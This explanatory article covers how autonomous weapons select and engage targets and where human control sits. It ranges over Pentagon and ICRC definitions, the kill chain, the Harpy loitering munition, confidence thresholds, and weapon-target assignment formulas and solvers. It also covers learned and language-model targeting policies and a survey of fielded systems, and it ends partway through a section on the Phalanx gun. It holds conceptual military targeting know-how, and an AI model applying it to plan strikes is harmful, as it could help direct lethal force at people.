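# How autonomous weapons choose what to engage, and where human control should sit

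## What does an autonomous weapon choose, and what has already been chosen for it?

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects targets and engages them (applies force to them) without further human action. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles and rockets aimed at ships, bases and vehicles. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) reports that at least 30 countries had such defences. Far fewer autonomous weapons search for targets over enemy territory. Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 but have yet to agree even on a definition.

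The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is one of the weapons that search for their targets. It is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack, then flies into it and explodes. The Harpy attacks air-defence radars by homing in on the radio waves they give off. IAI advertises it as "fully autonomous" in its brochure *HARPY* (2025).

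Suppose an air force wants to clear a corridor for its aircraft. A commander decides that the radars in a certain region are worth attacking, that a strike anywhere in that region is acceptable, and that the Harpy is the right weapon. Programmers have already decided, perhaps years earlier, which radio signals the weapon will treat as an enemy radar. An operator launches it towards the search area from land or sea. After launch, no person has a say in what it attacks. The Harpy can search for up to nine hours, according to CEPA, a policy institute. IAI, its manufacturer, advertises that the crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is. If three radars start transmitting during the search, the software determines which of them the weapon hits and when.

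The weapon's target profile is the pattern of sensor readings it looks for. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives as examples the shape, the infrared or radar signature, and the speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. A profile describes a kind of thing rather than a particular one, so anything that produces the right readings fits it, including things the user did not mean to attack.

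### The six steps from detection to strike

Armed forces have a standard procedure for pursuing a target that turns up during an operation. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Officers call this sequence the kill chain, and we can use it to see how much of the work a weapon like the Harpy takes over.

In the find step, sensors detect something that might be a target. The commander's priorities guide this search, since staff are supposed to know what they are looking for before they point a sensor anywhere. In the fix step, staff turn more sensors on the target until they have confirmed what it is and located it precisely enough to hit. They then track it continuously, and if they lose it, they may have to return to the fix step or even the find step.

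The target step is often the longest. Staff decide what effect they want, match a weapon to it, estimate the harm to anything nearby, check the no-strike list and obtain approval to attack. They also check the rules of engagement, the orders that lay down in what circumstances and within what limits forces may fight. And they check the law of war, which imposes three duties on anyone who attacks:

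- Distinction: attackers must direct force only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: attackers must not strike if they expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive beside the military advantage.
- Precautions: those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians.

In the engage step, the weapon's operator receives the order and fires. In the assess step, staff use sensors to check the result and decide whether to attack again.

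"Select" and "engage", the two verbs in nearly every definition of an autonomous weapon, cover the middle and end of this sequence. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's policy on such weapons, defines target selection as identifying a particular target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. This happens in the fix and target steps, and engaging is the fifth step. The Harpy finds, fixes and attacks a radar in a single flight, but it does not carry out the target step in anything like the Air Force's sense. It does not review the no-strike list or make a new estimate of who lives beside the radar. If people did these things at all, they did them before the launch, for the whole search area at once.

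Identifying an object is only part of validating it as a target. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, excerpted in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016), a valid target must perform some function for the enemy that bears on the commander's objectives, and attacking it must comply with the law of war. The manual lists a mobile radar as an example of a possible target. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification, which are whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is, and, where possible, what it intends. A radar signal reveals a good deal about the type of platform but much less about the other criteria, so the commander has to account for those in advance by choosing where and when to send the weapon.

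The Pentagon approved an unpublished revision of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. A human operator initiates every action under the existing procedure, but under the revision artificial intelligence is expected to start some steps while a person supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

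### Two definitions and a bomb between them

The Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a class of target or a model of tank does not. An operator who sends a Harpy after "enemy radars" has therefore selected no target in the department's sense, so the weapon is autonomous.

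Under the same wording, a large family of missiles does not count as autonomous. A fighter pilot can fire at an aircraft too far away for the missile's own seeker to detect. The missile flies to a point in the sky, switches on its seeker and attacks what it finds there, and the pilot cannot call it back. The department treats it as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures maximize the likelihood that only the aircraft the pilot chose will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how crews use the missile and cannot be determined from the hardware alone.

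The ICRC also defines autonomous weapons as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, but it explains how this happens. After a person activates the weapon, it applies force when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised target profile. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. A weapon does not count as autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that somebody has already defined.

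The two wordings classify the sensor-fuzed weapon differently. This bomb releases smaller munitions over a group of tanks, and each munition has its own seeker that homes in on a vehicle. Scharre and Horowitz place it among the weapons for which a human selects the targets, because the pilot has picked the group. The ICRC lists sensor-fuzed munitions among the autonomous weapons already in use. Both describe the bomb accurately, but Scharre and Horowitz ask whether a person chose this group of tanks, while the ICRC asks what triggers each small munition, which is a match between a sensor reading and a target profile. Under the American wording, the classification could change from one sortie to the next. A pilot who releases the bomb over a column he has picked out is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If he released it over a valley where tanks of some type might be passing, he would have selected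 only a type of tank, not the specific group that the wording requires. The contrast is plainer with mines, which the ICRC treats as crude autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's directive excludes by name.

Even when a person has selected a group of targets, the group can scatter before the weapon arrives. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks presumed to be from the formation, it is unclear whether it is still carrying out the commander's selection or making its own. The directive does not specify how cohesive a group of targets must be.

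How broadly to define autonomous weapons is disputed. Scharre and Horowitz argued in 2015 that a definition covering many existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, because the worry is about what greater autonomy might bring, not about equipment that armies have used for decades. This objection is stronger against a ban on all autonomous weapons than against the ICRC's position, which is to prohibit only those that are unpredictable or target people and to restrict the rest.

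In *Defining Autonomy*, two analysts at CSIS, a Washington research institute, also argue that the definition should be widened. They want it to include the software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones at once, because targets are increasingly selected there rather than in the munition. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive. No revised text appears to be public, so the definitions above are those of 2023.

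### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses different terms, based on the idea of a decision loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an engagement after activation. The first roughly matches the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, and the second its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The Harpy is an example of the third.

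The Pentagon avoids the phrase "human in the loop." CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase appeared nowhere in department policy, and the 2023 definitions don't use it either.

Manufacturers use the labels loosely. IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) describes the Harpy's sister weapon as "supervised by remote human-in-the-loop mission control", with the option to abort. But supervising and aborting are the role of a person on the loop. Readers cannot tell from the label whether an operator must also give approval before a Harop dives.

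A weapon can have more than one label. IAI sells the smaller Mini Harpy with a choice between "man in the loop" and fully autonomous operation. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which would put the operator in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on the choice to let it act alone as well as on its technical capacity. That seems right for describing a given mission, but it would be too generous for deciding which weapons need scrutiny, because a commander under pressure can change a setting. Under the Pentagon's directive, weapons with both modes go through the review required for autonomous ones, unless an exemption applies.

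### Autonomy and artificial intelligence

None of these definitions mentions intelligence. Scharre and Horowitz separate three things that people conflate under the word autonomy: the relation between the machine and the person in charge, the complexity of the machine, and the task it performs. A toaster and a mine both work by a simple mechanical response with no human in the loop, but the mine is alarming because of its task.

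A weapon can select targets by a fixed rule. A mine does so by pressure or contact, and the Harpy was attacking radars on its own in the early 1990s, long before current machine learning. Simple machinery can also leave the selection to a person. The German Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres, then used two underwater microphones to steer towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews chose a ship before firing, and the microphones corrected their aim.

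A weapon can carry a learned model and still leave the final choice of targets to a person. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, quadcopter drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, the drones carried AI that could correct their course after they lost the radio link and could pick out and rank targets by camera, but operators still selected the final target groups on their screens. On that account, the drones were semi-autonomous because people made the final selection.

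Russia's V2U drone may both use learned software and select its own targets. Ukrainian intelligence has called it autonomous, and it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets with no operator involved. According to CSIS's study, however, nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the weapon itself, though Russia has come closest. Users may be unable to predict or explain what learned software will do, which affects whether they can control an autonomous weapon but doesn't determine whether a weapon is autonomous.

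### Choosing a target and choosing the conditions

The ICRC objects when some advocates of autonomous weapons speak of the machine's "decision". In the first edition of its paper (2025), it insists that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. It also holds that the user does not choose the specific target. The two statements are compatible because they concern different choices. A pilot who fires at a particular formation chooses the target, while a commander who sends a Harpy chooses the conditions under which the machine will select one, namely an area, a period, a target profile and a start time.

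Militaries routinely set conditions for an attack in advance and have a person apply them. In the U.S. Air Force, a headquarters can delegate the authority to engage to an aircrew, along with criteria the crew must meet before releasing a weapon. But the crew can still hold fire if the criteria are met and it notices something wrong, such as a column of buses beside the radar. A weapon that only matches sensor readings against a profile will hold fire for the buses only if someone anticipated them and gave it a way to detect them.

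For this reason the ICRC asks more of a commander who chooses conditions than of one who chooses a target. The commander choosing conditions must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as it is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. One officer can plausibly do that for a weapon active for 20 minutes over empty sea. If the weapon is active for nine hours over a populated province, the officer would have to foresee where people and vehicles will be long after the launch.

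## How does the weapon decide what to engage?

After launch, an autonomous weapon's software detects objects, follows them, compares them with the target profile and, if several match, ranks them and chooses a weapon for each. Before firing, it checks that it is still within the limits its users set. *Target profiles* (Moyes, 2019), a discussion paper for the British non-profit Article 36, depicts this as a process that runs from sensor to analysis to force without human engagement. But people prepare every stage in advance by writing the profile, choosing the thresholds and assigning the values, and these choices largely determine what the weapon will attack.

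Few weapons need the whole series of steps. A mine goes almost directly from sensor to force. A Harpy must recognise a radar, but it has no weapons to allocate because it is itself the munition. A ship facing a dozen missiles must complete every step within seconds. The steps can also happen in different machines. For example, a radar on one vehicle can pass its data to software in a command post, which then orders a launcher somewhere else to fire. A draft text that went before a UN expert group in 2026 allows for this. It describes an autonomous weapon as one or more weapons combined with "functionally integrated technological components" that identify and select targets, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

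### From a sensor reading to a match

Detection means separating an object from its background. A radar receives echoes from waves, rain and birds as well as from missiles, so the software registers a detection only when an echo is stronger than the background by a set margin. Lowering the margin lets the radar detect fainter or more distant objects but also produces more false detections.

Tracking links detections from successive moments into the path of one object. The software estimates where the object is, how fast it is moving and where it should appear next, then looks for a new detection near that point. A track can show what no single detection can, such as whether an aircraft is turning towards a ship. But when two vehicles pass close together, the software may attach new detections to the wrong track and attribute everything it has recorded about one vehicle to the other.

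To classify a track, the weapon compares it with the target profile. In an older missile-defence system, the profile might be a few numerical ranges for speed, size on radar and heading. In a newer weapon, it might be a neural network trained on images of military vehicles. In *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, Moyes (2019) calls a profile a technical necessity for any system that finds and strikes targets independently. Article 36 calls profiles a simplification of reality in a podcast.

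The simplification matters even when the sensor works perfectly. Matching a signal to an enemy radar does not show a Harpy whether the radar stands at an anti-aircraft battery or on the roof of a school. A more sensitive receiver would not help, because the profile includes nothing about the radar's site.

### The confidence threshold

A modern recogniser usually gives an object a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which the weapon will treat the object as a target. Lowering this threshold makes the weapon miss fewer real targets but mistake more other objects for targets, and raising it does the opposite. Better sensors or training can reduce both kinds of error at once.

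The value of raising the recogniser's threshold for flagging a target depends on what is in the area. Suppose the area contains 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian ones, and the recogniser flags 95% of the military vehicles and 2% of the civilian ones. It then flags 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones, so about half of the flags are wrong. If a higher threshold lowers those rates to 80% and 0.1%, the recogniser flags 16 military vehicles and about 1 civilian one.

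| Setting and area | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, 20 military and 980 civilian | 19 | about 20 | 51% |
| High threshold, same area | 16 | about 1 | 6% |
| Low threshold, 20 military and 20 civilian | 19 | 0.4 on average | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from the high setting to the low one makes the system flag three more military vehicles as targets, but also about 19 more civilian ones, or roughly six for each extra military vehicle. Someone who looked only at the detection rates, 95% at the low threshold and 80% at the high one, could easily choose the worse setting.

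The reason is the base rate, meaning how common real targets are among everything the weapon looks at. At the low threshold, a military vehicle is 47.5 times as likely as a civilian one to set off a flag (95 divided by 2). But civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 49 to 1, so the two ratios almost cancel. The same recogniser's flags are right about 49% of the time here and 98% of the time in an area with equal numbers of both. A confidence figure on a screen therefore means little to someone who doesn't know what mix of objects the figure is based on.

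This gives users a reason to restrict where the weapon searches as well as what it searches for. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow, a critic of these weapons, endorses the suggestion that keeping them to narrowly restricted domains may make it much easier to tell legitimate targets from others. In the last row of the table, for example, removing most of the civilian traffic improves accuracy more than raising the threshold did, without causing the weapon to miss more targets. But the users' estimate of the traffic must be correct, and must still be correct hours later.

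Checking each vehicle twice can also reduce errors. If the errors were independent, requiring both checks to agree would leave 18 military vehicles and fewer than one civilian vehicle flagged. But errors are often not independent. A farm lorry that looks like an army lorry from above will still look like one two seconds later, so a second check with the same sensor adds almost nothing. A different kind of sensor is more useful, which is one reason the U.S. Air Force's procedure has staff turn further sensors on a target before they treat it as confirmed.

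Decision theory sets the threshold by comparing the harm from one wrong engagement, C, with the harm from letting one real target go, B. Engaging makes sense only if the probability that the object is a target exceeds C / (C + B). If a wrong engagement is nine times as bad as a miss, that probability must exceed 90%. If the two are equally bad, it must exceed 50%, so the flags at the low threshold above, which are right 49% of the time, would still not justify engaging.

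For a ship's last line of defence, the threshold may be much lower. If failing to stop a missile (B) is 19 times as bad as wasting shots on a flock of birds (C), the rule sets the firing threshold at a probability of just 5%. That is tolerable far out at sea in wartime, where nearly everything that approaches fast and low is hostile, but it would be appalling near a civilian airport, where C includes shooting down an airliner. The formula doesn't supply B or C, so whoever sets the threshold judges, even if only implicitly, how many civilian deaths would be as bad as missing a target.

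### Which threat first, and with which weapon

When several objects pass the threshold, the software has to rank them. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) describes air defence as a repeating cycle of four tasks: threat assessment, target selection, weapon-target assignment and evaluation of the results. Threat assessment estimates how likely each object is to strike something the defender wants to protect, from its type (drone, fighter, missile) and signs of intent, such as its trajectory and its distance from the defended zone. If there are more attackers than the defence can handle, target selection picks the most dangerous.

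Weapon-target assignment is the mathematical problem of deciding which weapon to use against which target. It goes back to the 1950s. Manne (1958), in *A Target-Assignment Problem*, treated it as a relative of the problem of assigning people to jobs, with the complication that a weapon may miss. The standard version is to choose the assignment that will

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

where:

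- j runs over the targets and i over the weapons;
- Vⱼ is the value of target j;
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys target j;
- xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i goes to target j, and 0 if it does not;
- Σⱼ means "add up over all targets" and Πᵢ means "multiply together over all weapons".

Each weapon can be assigned to at most one target. A weapon sent at a target has a 1 − pᵢⱼ chance of failing. If the shots succeed or fail independently, multiplying these chances for all the weapons sent at a target gives the probability that it survives. Multiplying that probability by the target's value, then summing over all targets, gives the total value expected to survive.

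Suppose a defender has three interceptors and faces two incoming missiles. The first missile would do 10 units of damage and the second 6, and each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target. If two interceptors target the first missile and one targets the second, the expected damage is 10 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.7. If one targets the first and two target the second, it is 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 3.54. If all three target the first, it rises to 6.27 because the second missile arrives unopposed.

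If the second missile's value rises from 6 to 12, two interceptors on the first missile leave 4.5 and two on the second leave 4.08, so the best choice is now to fire both at the second. The only change is that somebody has decided that what the second missile is heading for, perhaps a power station rather than a barracks, matters more than they had thought. The missiles, sensors and interceptors are the same. Whoever sets the values therefore helps determine what the weapon engages, even if that person is far away.

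In that example the value belongs to the missile, but defenders often care instead about the things under attack. Hosein and Athans study that version in *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, where the attacker aims missiles at valuable assets and the defence tries to limit the damage. Suppose two missiles are heading for a base worth 10 and one for a depot worth 6, and any missile that gets through destroys what it hits. The defender has two interceptors, each with a 70% chance of stopping a missile. Saving the base requires both to succeed, which happens 49% of the time, for an expected saving of 4.9. Firing both at the missile heading for the depot saves it 91% of the time, for an expected saving of 5.46. The best assignment therefore leaves the more valuable site undefended. An officer might accept that reasoning, or might refuse because the base is full of people. The software's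 calculation includes those people only if someone counted them when setting the base's value at 10.

### Why the problem is hard, and what solvers do about it

A person can check every option with three interceptors, but with 20 different weapons and 20 targets there are 20^20 ways to give each weapon a target, or about a hundred million billion billion. Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem of assigning weapons to targets is NP-complete. This means no known method is guaranteed to find the best answer in every case without the computing time growing extremely fast as the number of weapons and targets increases.

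Some special cases are easy. If all the interceptors are identical, the planner can assign them one at a time, each to the target where it reduces the expected damage most. *On Optimum Target Assignments* (denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling, 1959) gives efficient solutions for early models of this sort. *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* (Hong, 2026) proves that if the threats are identical too, a single salvo does best when it spreads the interceptors as evenly as possible.

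The one-at-a-time method can fail badly when weapons differ. Suppose two targets are worth 10 points each. Weapon A has a 90% chance of destroying the first and an 80% chance of destroying the second, while weapon B's chances are 80% and 10%. The method makes the best single assignment first, so it sends A to the first target and leaves B for the second. The expected value of the surviving targets is then 10 points. Swapping the weapons reduces it to 4, because B is nearly as good as A against the first target but much worse against the second. A large battle may involve thousands of such interactions.

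For decades, planners settled for heuristics, which are methods that usually find a good answer without guaranteeing the best one. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), written for President Reagan's missile-defence programme, cites the hardness of the problem as its reason for using them. But nobody could tell how far a heuristic's answer was from the best. In *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (2003), Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues reported that no exact method could then handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. They devised ways to calculate a lower bound on the surviving value for a whole family of assignments. A solver can discard any family whose lower bound is higher than the best answer found so far, which allowed them to solve cases of up to 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly.

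Current solvers handle much larger problems. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) solved problems with up to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. Their method treats each possible set of weapons for a target as one pattern. There are too many patterns to list, so the solver starts with a few promising ones, calculates which missing patterns could improve the result, adds only those, and repeats. Pytlak and colleagues ran a version of this method on 400 weapons and 400 targets in about half a second on an ordinary desktop processor.

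NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and hard cases still occur. In the same experiments, assigning 5,000 weapons to 5,000 targets took 22 seconds, and adding 2,500 more weapons raised the time to almost 20 minutes. For small battles, *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) shows that when the number of targets is fixed, a program can get as close to the best answer as the user likes in a manageable time. Computing the assignment is no longer the obstacle for the numbers a single ship or battery is likely to face. The weak points are the inputs, which are the values people choose and the hit probabilities they estimate from tests and past engagements.

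### Firing, looking and firing again

A defender with enough time can fire some interceptors, see what they hit, and then decide whether to fire more. Officers call this shoot-look-shoot. In the example with three interceptors and missiles worth 10 and 6, the defender could fire one interceptor at each missile and keep the third in case either missile survives. The expected damage falls from 2.7 to about 1.8, and 49% of the time the third interceptor isn't fired.

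Planning several rounds ahead is much harder, because the software has to consider every way each round could turn out. Pytlak and colleagues avoid most of this work. Their solver plans all the remaining rounds as if nothing unexpected will happen, carries out only the first, observes which targets are left and plans again. In simulations with 400 weapons and 400 targets over three rounds, this roughly halved the total value of the surviving targets compared with firing everything in one salvo. About 40 targets survived either way, but the survivors were less valuable after three rounds. When 80 targets faced 20 weapons, observing between rounds made no difference, since there were never any spare weapons.

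These simulations also exposed a flaw in the basic formula. It has no penalty for firing, so as long as any target remains, the solver uses every weapon available. Pytlak and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for each weapon used. Holding fire can then be the best option when the remaining target is unimportant or the chance of a hit is poor. A person must also set this penalty, which affects how readily the weapon fires.

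### Drones that divide the targets among themselves

The solvers described so far need one computer that has all the data. A team of drones may not have one, since radio links fail and a central computer is an obvious thing to attack. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) proposes bidding instead. Each member of the team has the hit probabilities and costs of its own weapons, and all members share a list of targets with a value for each. A member calculates how much assigning each of its weapons to each target would improve the current plan, and sends these figures to the others as bids. Every member then sorts the same bids, accepts the highest, removes any others that involve the same weapon or the same targets, and repeats this with the bids that remain. The paper proves that the improvements from the accepted bids add up, so the team can accept many at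 once and use the radio less.

In the paper's simulations, the method produced better assignments with less communication than two earlier methods, one based on auctions and the other on game theory. It stops when no change to a single weapon would improve the plan, so it may miss the best plan. In the earlier example, the drones would send weapon A to the first target and B to the second and keep that assignment, because moving either weapon alone makes the plan worse and only a swap improves it. A commander may also struggle to follow what the team is doing. No drone has a full picture of the others' weapons, so there is no single place to look up why drone seven went for target three. The shared list of target values is the one thing that every drone uses and that a person can set in advance.

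### Rules, optimisers and learned policies

The calculations above use optimisation, in which people write down a goal and a solver finds the assignment that serves it best. Many systems instead use fixed rules, such as "engage the closest threat first". A third approach is reinforcement learning, in which a program plays through many simulated battles and adjusts itself towards choices that score well. The result is a policy, a neural network that turns the current situation directly into a choice of target.

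*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) compared a learned policy with a fixed rule for prioritising which drones to intercept. In the simulation, 50 explosive drones attacked an area containing three sites worth 2, 5 and 10, and four guns defended it. The noisy sensors recognised a medium-sized explosive charge as medium only 40% of the time. The rule scored each drone by its distance from the sites, the size and value of those sites and the drone's apparent explosive power. The learned policy trained for 80 million time steps. Over 500 simulated attacks, average damage was 52.14% of the possible maximum with the rule and 40.70% with the learned policy.

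Some of this large improvement may come from better information. The rule used only each drone's current position, while the policy also received earlier positions, which indicate speed and direction. The fastest drones flew three times as fast as the slowest, so a rule that took speed into account might perform closer to the policy. The simulated drones also followed paths fixed in advance and never reacted to the defence, whereas a human attacker would react after the first few raids.

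Anyone who reads the rule can see, before a shot is fired, that it leaves out speed, and can work out by hand which drone it would choose. Rules give people the most complete view of how the weapon chooses, but in this test they gave the worse defence.

Most people couldn't follow how an optimiser assigns 400 weapons, but they can read the values, probabilities and limits it uses and check that the assignment meets the limits. They can also ask what would change the assignment. In the example with two missiles, the choice changes when the second missile's value passes 10, so an officer who had set it at 9 would know the decision was close.

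With a learned policy, people can inspect the reward, the training scenarios and the test results. In Palmas's study, the reward was the explosive power of each drone that got through multiplied by the value of the site it hit, so the site values matter as much here as in the formula. It is much harder to see how the network gets from its inputs to a choice. The network was tiny by current standards, with two layers of 64 units, yet its weights do not correspond to reasons a person could read. Palmas lists better ways to explain its choices as future work. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) names limited interpretability as one of the limits on using such methods in safety-critical missions.

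Palmas intends the policy as a decision-support system that gives operators a ranked list to approve or change. Connecting the list directly to the guns would make the policy part of an autonomous weapon without changing the network. There would be pressure to do so, because each gun in the simulation is ready to fire again after half a second.

Autenrieb and Ostermann, at the German Aerospace Center, used a language model instead. At intervals, their program sent GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a text listing the distances, closing speeds and threat levels of ten incoming targets and the priorities of three sites, and asked which of ten interceptors should take which target. In the one scenario they report, with targets that did not manoeuvre, the interceptors stopped all ten. Conventional solvers did about as well. They emphasise that nobody had to choose the weights that balance distance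 against speed or priority. People still supplied the threat levels and priorities, though, and instructed the model to favour important sites. The model did the weighing in place of a formula that an officer could read.

They also argue that the approach is easier to interpret, because the model can add a sentence explaining its choice. That claim is open to some doubt, because a fluent explanation is not a record of how the model reached its answer, and an operator with two seconds to spare could not tell whether it was accurate. In their sample reply, the explanation is that the model has reassigned interceptors 4 and 8, but the assignment beside it is identical to the previous one in their sample prompt. The two samples may not belong together.

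Learning can also merge steps that used to be separate. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained one network to turn processed camera images directly into commands for an aircraft's controls, and the aircraft intercepted targets in real flights. The network steered the aircraft but did not choose among targets. If designers used the same approach to choose targets, there would be no separate score, ranking or list of values for anyone to examine.

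### The last checks before firing

After the software has paired a weapon with a target, it must still check that the engagement is permitted. Some checks are simple comparisons, such as whether the target is inside the area the commander set, whether the time limit has run out, and whether the target is on a no-strike list. The Pentagon's directive says a weapon that cannot keep to the intended time and area should end the engagement or get further input from its operator. Other checks repeat earlier steps, because the track may have broken or the score may have dropped below the threshold as the weapon got a closer view.

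The weapon can engage, wait or abort. It can wait to collect more readings or to save the shot for a more important target. If it aborts, it can return, keep searching or destroy itself, depending on the design. Waiting is often the safer choice for a weapon searching for vehicles but the more dangerous one for a ship with a missile 20 seconds away, so designers have to decide which outcome applies when the checks are inconclusive.

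The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed a much more ambitious check, which he calls an ethical governor, after the device that kept steam engines from running too fast. The governor is a separate layer of software between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out. One module turns sensor data into statements such as "the software has identified the target" or "the target is close to a cultural landmark". A second module compares these statements with prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and there is what Communications of the ACM calls a "human-generated obligation" to engage the target.

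If no prohibition applies and an obligation exists, the governor searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would do the least incidental harm. If the harm is still too great for the importance of the target, it blocks the attack. It also blocks the attack if either condition fails, and tells the operator which rule was responsible. Arkin's group built a prototype and demonstrated it in simulation. The design is easier to inspect than a learned policy. Every rule has a description in ordinary language, and a person can trace a blocked attack to the rule that stopped it, which nobody can do with a learned policy.

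But the governor's inputs are as uncertain as the classifier's. A target counts as identified when the recogniser's score meets a threshold that someone set before the mission. In the earlier example of an area with 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles, the low threshold would give the governor 39 vehicles marked as military, about 20 of them civilian. A rule against attacking civilian vehicles would not prevent attacks on those 20, because the software has labelled them military. Arkin's group acknowledged that their work assumes accurate identification is achievable, and expected that it eventually would be.

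This objection does not apply equally to every rule. The position of a mosque or a hospital on a map doesn't depend on the classifier, so a rule against firing near one can catch some of the classifier's mistakes. A governor is useful to the extent that it has information the classifier did not produce. Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, goes further and calls the whole concept of a governor misleading and dangerous, because it does not properly address the moral problems it is supposed to solve. Sparrow also rejects the idea that "ethical robots" would avoid the problems caused by a limited ability to tell targets apart.

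The governor's final test is whether the harm is too great for the importance of the target. The software can estimate the harm from the weapon's blast radius and from what its sensors detect nearby, but those sensors cannot measure a target's military importance. A person has to enter that figure before the mission, when the target may be a vehicle that nobody has yet seen.

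## In which weapons does a person approve, supervise or only launch?

At least 89 countries had air defences with automatic targeting, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. That is far more than the 30 or so that Scharre and Horowitz reported, probably because SIPRI included defences whose operators must approve every launch. The human role in these defences, and in weapons that search for targets, ranges from ordering each shot to setting up a search and waiting for the result.

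| Weapon | What the software selects | What a person does | Time to intervene | What limits the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun (ships) | Objects flying at the ship within a set range of speeds | Switches it on, watches, can stop it | Seconds | Short range, speed limits |
| Aegis (warships), automatic mode | Incoming anti-ship cruise missiles | Switches the mode on, watches, can stop it | Often under a minute | Use in self-defence only |
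| Patriot, Iron Dome (land) | Incoming missiles or rockets | Approves each launch, or watches and can stop it | Depends on the threat | The area it defends |
| Trophy (tanks) | Incoming rockets and anti-tank missiles | Switches it on or off | None for a single shot | The vehicle's surroundings |
| Super aEgis II (sentry gun) | People, by heat and movement | Unlocks the gun and orders it to fire | No fixed limit | A fixed post |
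| Dual-Mode Brimstone (missile) | Armoured vehicles | Sets the area and type of target | None after launch, unless the crew guides it by laser | The chosen area |
| Sensor-fuzed bomb | Vehicles beneath each small munition | Picks a group of vehicles, releases the bomb | None after release | The ground under the munitions |
| Harpy (loitering munition) | Radars that are transmitting | Sets the search area, launches | None after launch | The area, how long it can fly |
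| Ukrainian attack drone with last-stage guidance | Nothing: it follows what the pilot marked | Flies the drone, marks the target | Until the link fails | The last few hundred metres |
| Russian Molniya drone, as Ukraine describes it | An object such as a propane tank | Programs the site to attack | None after launch | The route, the types of object it can recognise |

### Ships, cities and tanks

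The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun used as a ship's last defence. Its software checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only at objects whose speed is within limits the crew can adjust. None of these checks identifies whose object it is. Some air defences send a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but guns like the Phalanx seldom have this equipment, and an aircraft that fails to answer could be an enemy or an airliner. Crews therefore usually load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and mark zones where it is safe to fire.

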